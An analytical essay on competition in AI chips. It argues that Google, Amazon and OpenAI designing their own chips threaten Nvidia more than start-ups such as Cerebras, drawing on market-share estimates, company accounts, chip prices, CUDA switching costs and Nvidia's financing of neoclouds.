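Nvidia's largest customers may threaten it more than small entrants do, although according to disruption theory a leading firm should worry about small entrants that start with customers it neglects. Google and Amazon can design a chip, install it in their own data centres and buy fewer GPUs, without persuading anyone else to use it. The figures so far support this. Google's chips made up about a fifth of the AI computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025, while Cerebras's revenue is still about 0.2 percent of Nvidia's.

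### Nvidia's market share

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market range from about 60 to 90 percent, largely because they count different things.

The research group Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from company accounts and analysts' reports, and compares their computing power by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Its *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts Nvidia's share of computing power at over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives a similar figure of about three-fifths.

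The table shows how the shares changed. The 2024 figures are sums of Epoch's estimates for individual chips, and the 2025 figures are based on Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same measure.

| Designer | Share of computing power sold, first quarter of 2024 | Share, last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62% | 66% |
| Google | 13% | 22% |
| Amazon | 14% | 5% |
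| AMD | 6% | 5% |
| Huawei | 5% | 3% |

Nvidia's share did not fall in this period, although Google's rose considerably. Amazon's apparent decline is less certain, because Epoch is least confident in its Amazon estimates and its original figure for Amazon in late 2025 was well above Voronoi's.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can do. The figures therefore measure what companies have sold, and show little about how fast the chips run in practice or whether anyone is using them. Epoch also tracks only the five designers in the table, so start-ups don't appear. If they did, the measure would undervalue them. A Cerebras wafer can do about as many 8-bit operations as three and a half B200s, but it has about 2,600 times the memory bandwidth of one B200, so a large shift of decode to Cerebras would hardly show up in these figures.

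Nvidia's share of spending is higher than its share of computing power. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80 percent of the market for high-end data-centre chips. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan's asset management business puts its share of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025 at 83 percent, according to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026). High prices could explain most of the difference from Epoch's figure. If Nvidia supplies 60 percent of computing power and charges three times as much per unit as everyone else, it collects about 82 percent of the revenue.

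Inference is much harder to measure separately, because buyers use the same GPUs for both training and inference. In June, Chen (2026) wrote in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance was extending into inference. Press reports have put its share of inference at 74 percent, but that figure means little unless we know whether it refers to spending, chips or tokens.

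We also can't work out a company's share of inference from Epoch's figures for computing power, because chips can differ in how many tokens they produce per operation. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. If two companies each supply half of the computing power, but one company's chips produce twice as many tokens per operation, that company supplies two-thirds of the tokens.

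### Cerebras's accounts

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026 (Tunguz, 2026, *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*). Cerebras had core revenue of $230.9 million in its latest quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*), equal to less than five hours of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

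Cerebras's core revenue rose by 70 percent over the year, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110 percent. Cerebras's revenue therefore went from about 0.27 percent of Nvidia's to about 0.21 percent. Nvidia added about $56 billion in quarterly sales and Cerebras about $95 million.

Core revenue is Cerebras's own measure. Its reported revenue was $210.8 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). To calculate core revenue, Cerebras leaves out money that it passes on and adds back $36.4 million for warrants, which give large customers the right to buy its shares. Accountants deduct these from revenue, and the warrants do work much like a discount. The company is still losing money. Its adjusted operating margin was −14 percent, better than the −24 percent it had forecast, but that figure excludes costs such as the $155.1 million it paid staff in shares.

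Cerebras raised $5.5 billion when it went public in May 2026, and its shares rose 68 percent on their first day, according to The Daily Upside's *In AI Chip Race, Nvidia’s Biggest Customers Become Competitors*. The shares were trading below the offer price by November, until the quarter's results lifted them almost 18 percent.

Cerebras expects core revenue of $940 million to $960 million in 2026 and about three times as much in 2027. Customers have also signed contracts worth about $26 billion for work it has yet to deliver. Its expected 2027 revenue would equal less than three days of Nvidia's current data-centre revenue, and the $26 billion in contracts would equal about three weeks.

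OpenAI accounts for a significant part of these orders. Cerebras has also made agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, but the total rose by only about $1 billion in three months, which suggests to Wheatley that the newer deals may be small. However, the total may not include the Microsoft deal, because Cerebras signed it about a month before announcing the results, probably after the quarter had ended.

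A large customer can greatly help an entrant, as Compaq helped the disk-drive maker Conner, but the entrant then depends on that customer's plans. OpenAI, a Cerebras customer, is also having its own chip designed, so Cerebras could lose business to it, as Nvidia could.

Etched is harder to assess because it is a private company and doesn't publish accounts like these. Orders or a high valuation would show only what customers and investors expect of it.

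### Customers that make their own chips

Epoch's estimates of chip prices show why a large buyer would want to design its own chips. The table lists each chip's price divided by its computing power. For Google's and Amazon's chips, the price is roughly what each company pays its suppliers.

| Chip | Estimated price | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Price per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
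| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,600 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.5 | $10,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.7 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.3 | $5,000 |

On these estimates, Google pays less than a third as much for computing power as someone buying B300s. The real saving is smaller, because the prices exclude what Google and Amazon spend on their own engineers, and because peak arithmetic speed predicts decode performance poorly.

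A very large buyer can recover the cost of those engineers quickly. Suppose a chip and its software cost $1 billion to develop, and each H100 equivalent costs $10,000 less than buying from Nvidia. The project breaks even at 100,000 H100 equivalents. Google's chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 came to 976,000 H100 equivalents. To break even, a start-up with the same costs would have to find enough outside customers and give them part of the saving to make them switch.

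At B300 prices, the same amount of computing power would have cost Google about $16.6 billion. That is an upper limit on what Nvidia lost to Google's chips in the quarter. The real loss was probably far smaller, because Google would have bought less at Nvidia's prices, and if Nvidia couldn't meet demand, it could sell other customers the GPUs that Google didn't buy. But even a tenth of $16.6 billion would exceed Cerebras's expected revenue for all of 2026.

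Google's TPUs have made it unusually independent of Nvidia. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of these chips. Amazon is well behind. Epoch is fairly confident that Amazon's suppliers shipped more than two million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, but two million of them have less than half the computing power of the chips Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025.

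A company's size doesn't guarantee that its chips will succeed either. Microsoft launched its Maia 200 inference chip in January 2026 and Meta introduced four AI chips in March, but according to Epoch, both have produced far fewer chips than Google or Amazon.

Google has also started to compete with Nvidia for other companies' business. Its TPU customers include the trading firm Citadel Securities and Anthropic, which has signed an expanded deal for several gigawatts of capacity. Until recently, customers could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud and Trainium chips through Amazon's. In April 2026 both companies indicated they might sell the chips directly, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. If Google's business with other companies grows, it will need to support software it didn't write, as Nvidia does, and will lose some of the advantage of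 designing chips only for itself.

OpenAI is working on a chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom, which also helps Google make TPUs. In October 2025 the two companies announced plans for 10 gigawatts of custom chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) notes that Jalapeño had not shipped in volume by July 2026, so it had hardly begun to replace GPUs. The share of ChatGPT's work that it takes over will be a better test of the chip than any speed OpenAI claims for it.

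### From 83 percent to 39?

Future contracts look much worse for Nvidia than current sales. Cembalest calculates that Nvidia's GPUs account for only 39 percent of the computing capacity that leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy. Broadcom's custom chips account for 24 percent, Google's TPUs for 16, AMD's GPUs for 15 and Amazon's Trainium for 6, which leaves practically nothing for start-ups.

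The headline of the Chinese report presents this as a fall from 83 percent to 39, but the earlier figure covers what all buyers have already spent, and the later one covers what a few of them have promised to buy. AI developers were probably never typical customers. Air Street Press counts deals that companies have disclosed in gigawatts:

| Developer | Nvidia | Other designers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 gigawatts | 16 gigawatts (10 of Broadcom's custom chips, 6 of AMD's GPUs) |
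| Anthropic | 1 gigawatt | 5 gigawatts |

Nvidia's share here is 34 percent, close to Cembalest's figure. For comparison, Cerebras has secured 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027. If all of it went to OpenAI, it would be less than 3 percent of OpenAI's 26 gigawatts.

Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet, and companies may delay or cancel some of it. It is also only part of the market, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's share may grow quickly. If leading AI developers made 40 percent of future purchases and bought 39 percent of their computing power from Nvidia, while everyone else bought 65 percent from it, Nvidia's overall share would be about 55 percent.

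Nvidia's sales can grow even while its market share falls. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued while Nvidia's share fell from 65 to 55 percent in one year, Nvidia would still sell more than twice as much computing power as it did a year earlier.

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter, 71 percent more than a year earlier. Their share of Nvidia's data-centre sales still fell from about 69 to 56 percent, because sales to other customers nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. We would expect a falling share if hyperscalers were replacing some GPUs with their own chips. But they also rent GPUs from other operators, and Nvidia doesn't include sales to those operators in its hyperscaler figure. Microsoft, for example, has a commitment from the cloud company Nscale for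 200,000 GB300 GPUs. Sales to hyperscalers also grew slightly faster than other data-centre sales from the previous quarter to the latest one.

Hyperscalers also own more of the world's AI computing power than their purchases from Nvidia alone would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, but accounted for only about half of the revenue from Nvidia's main AI chips between 2023 and 2025.

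### How hard it is to leave CUDA

Koh explains that a company that builds its products on CUDA ties its code to Nvidia. It may therefore stay with Nvidia even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. How much this matters depends on how much the company spends on chips.

A hyperscaler that spends $10 billion a year on inference might need 200 engineers, at $500,000 each, to spend a year moving its models to a new chip. The move would cost $100 million, which the hyperscaler would recover within a year if the new chip cut its inference costs by more than 1 percent. A smaller company that spends $10 million a year might need only five engineers, but they would cost $2.5 million, so the new chip would have to cut its costs by 25 percent to recover that in a year. CUDA therefore protects Nvidia's sales to small customers better than its sales to large ones.

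A company that designs its own chip has further advantages. Its engineers need to support only the programs the company runs, while a start-up must support whatever code its customers bring. The company can also change its AI model to suit the chip. People who use Google's AI models never have to deal with a TPU, because they send a request over the internet and get text back.

Cerebras gets around CUDA in a similar way, by renting out models that run on its wafers, so customers need to change very little of their own software. Its revenue from cloud and other services rose 265 percent from a year earlier to $141.9 million, while its hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. But renting out models means Cerebras has to pay for the data centres and wait to be paid, and it is already looking at ways to finance them.

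The contracts of 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence that large AI companies can switch away from Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic have together ordered nearly twice as much capacity from other designers as from Nvidia, and both would suffer badly if their models ran poorly on those designers' chips. But the contracts don't show how much switching cost or how much of the capacity is for inference. OpenAI's AMD order is also weak evidence about unconventional designs, since AMD's chips are GPUs too.

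Academic AI papers, by contrast, mostly mention Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press, which tracks these mentions, projects that Nvidia will have about 91 percent of them in 2026. AMD's nearly doubled to 472, but that is still only 1 percent of the total. Groq's chips have 264 mentions and Cerebras's 242, often in papers co-written by people from the company that makes the chip. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7 percent even though Google was buying huge numbers of them, so papers are a poor guide to what large AI companies use. They are better evidence of what small teams without their own software engineers find easy to use, and CUDA still seems to be the default for such teams.

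Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that smaller rivals such as AMD had already begun to win over buyers, and that the resignation would probably reinforce the shift. It is too early for this to appear in sales figures.

### Memory, loans and new GPUs

Even a customer that can stop using CUDA needs someone to make its chips. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, which is more than it earns in data-centre revenue in three and a half quarters at the current rate. To the extent that these commitments cover memory and factory capacity, they leave less for rivals. They would also become a heavy burden for Nvidia if demand for GPUs fell.

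Scarce memory limits what a customer can save by designing its own chip. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that memory makes up 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components. A company with its own design avoids Nvidia's profit margin but still pays the high price of memory. For example, a custom chip that costs $10,000 to make, including $4,500 for memory, would cost $14,500 if memory prices doubled. Nvidia could absorb the same increase out of its profit on a comparable GPU that sells for $40,000.

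The shortage helps entrants whose chips don't need HBM. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told analysts that long waits for GPUs were giving the company an opportunity to sell its hardware. The shortage therefore protects Nvidia better against Google, Amazon and Etched, whose chips use HBM, than against Cerebras.

Old GPUs are another obstacle for anyone selling new hardware. Matsuoka compares costs per petabyte of data read from memory, a reasonable measure for large-scale decode on GPUs. An H100 that its owner has already paid off costs about 32 cents an hour to run and reads about 6 petabytes in that time, or 5.4 cents a petabyte. A new GB300 costs 17.4 cents a petabyte once its purchase price is included. A company with old GPUs can therefore undercut a newcomer on models that fit on them. Hyperscalers have many such GPUs, and a new cloud business has none. (Old GPUs also compete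 with Nvidia's new ones, so they protect the owners more than they protect Nvidia.)

Matsuoka estimates that a newcomer putting its own chip into a new data centre has a 25 percent chance of success and a 41 percent chance of a loss. In the remaining cases, the result is mediocre. These estimates depend on many assumptions about prices and demand. The measure also works badly for SRAM-based chips, which can read their memory much faster than they can use the data.

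Nvidia also helps customers borrow. Many of its buyers are neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out GPUs and have less cash than hyperscalers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a count by the news site The Information that by July 2026 Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres. It had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion in AI cloud companies. Some of the guarantees oblige Nvidia to pay a landlord if the tenant defaults, which reduces the risk to lenders. Nvidia's investments help cover costs that lenders won't finance.

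Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of GPUs and borrows $700 million of the price for four years, repaying the principal at the end. If Nvidia's support lowers its interest rate from 15 percent to 10 percent, it saves $35 million a year, or $140 million in all. To offset that saving, a rival without such support would have to charge about 10 percent, or $100 million, less for equally good chips. The discount can be smaller than the saving because a lower price also means a smaller loan. Few start-ups could afford to guarantee their customers' leases.

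But the guarantees could cost Nvidia a lot if neoclouds get into financial trouble. In October, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15 to 20 percent in a week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 percent. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has since said that the company will be selective in its support and expects operators to bring their own capital. Tunguz argues that this will push Nvidia back towards the hyperscalers, which are trying to replace its chips. Other customers' share of data-centre revenue slipped from 45.3 to 44.1 percent in the latest quarter, but such a small change may be unrelated to financing.

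Most neoclouds build no competing chips, as Tunguz says. He says the same of AI developers, but OpenAI does build them, and Anthropic was reportedly considering its own design in 2026. Financing does little to keep customers like Google, which can pay for their own data centres.

Nvidia is also protected by how quickly it replaces its own products. It had recorded no sales of its Rubin generation by the end of July 2026, but shipped $20 billion worth in the following quarter, almost 90 times Cerebras's core revenue. A Rubin GPU can read its memory twice as fast as a B200, so a start-up that planned its chip to beat the B200 will now find it much harder to compete.

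Google could more easily withstand falling behind Nvidia. If Nvidia doubled the B300's computing power without raising its price, a buyer would pay about $8,500 per H100 equivalent. Google would still pay only about $5,000 for the same computing power from its TPU v7, excluding engineering costs. But Google's slower chips would need more electricity and space to do the same work, which matters more as data centres run short of power.
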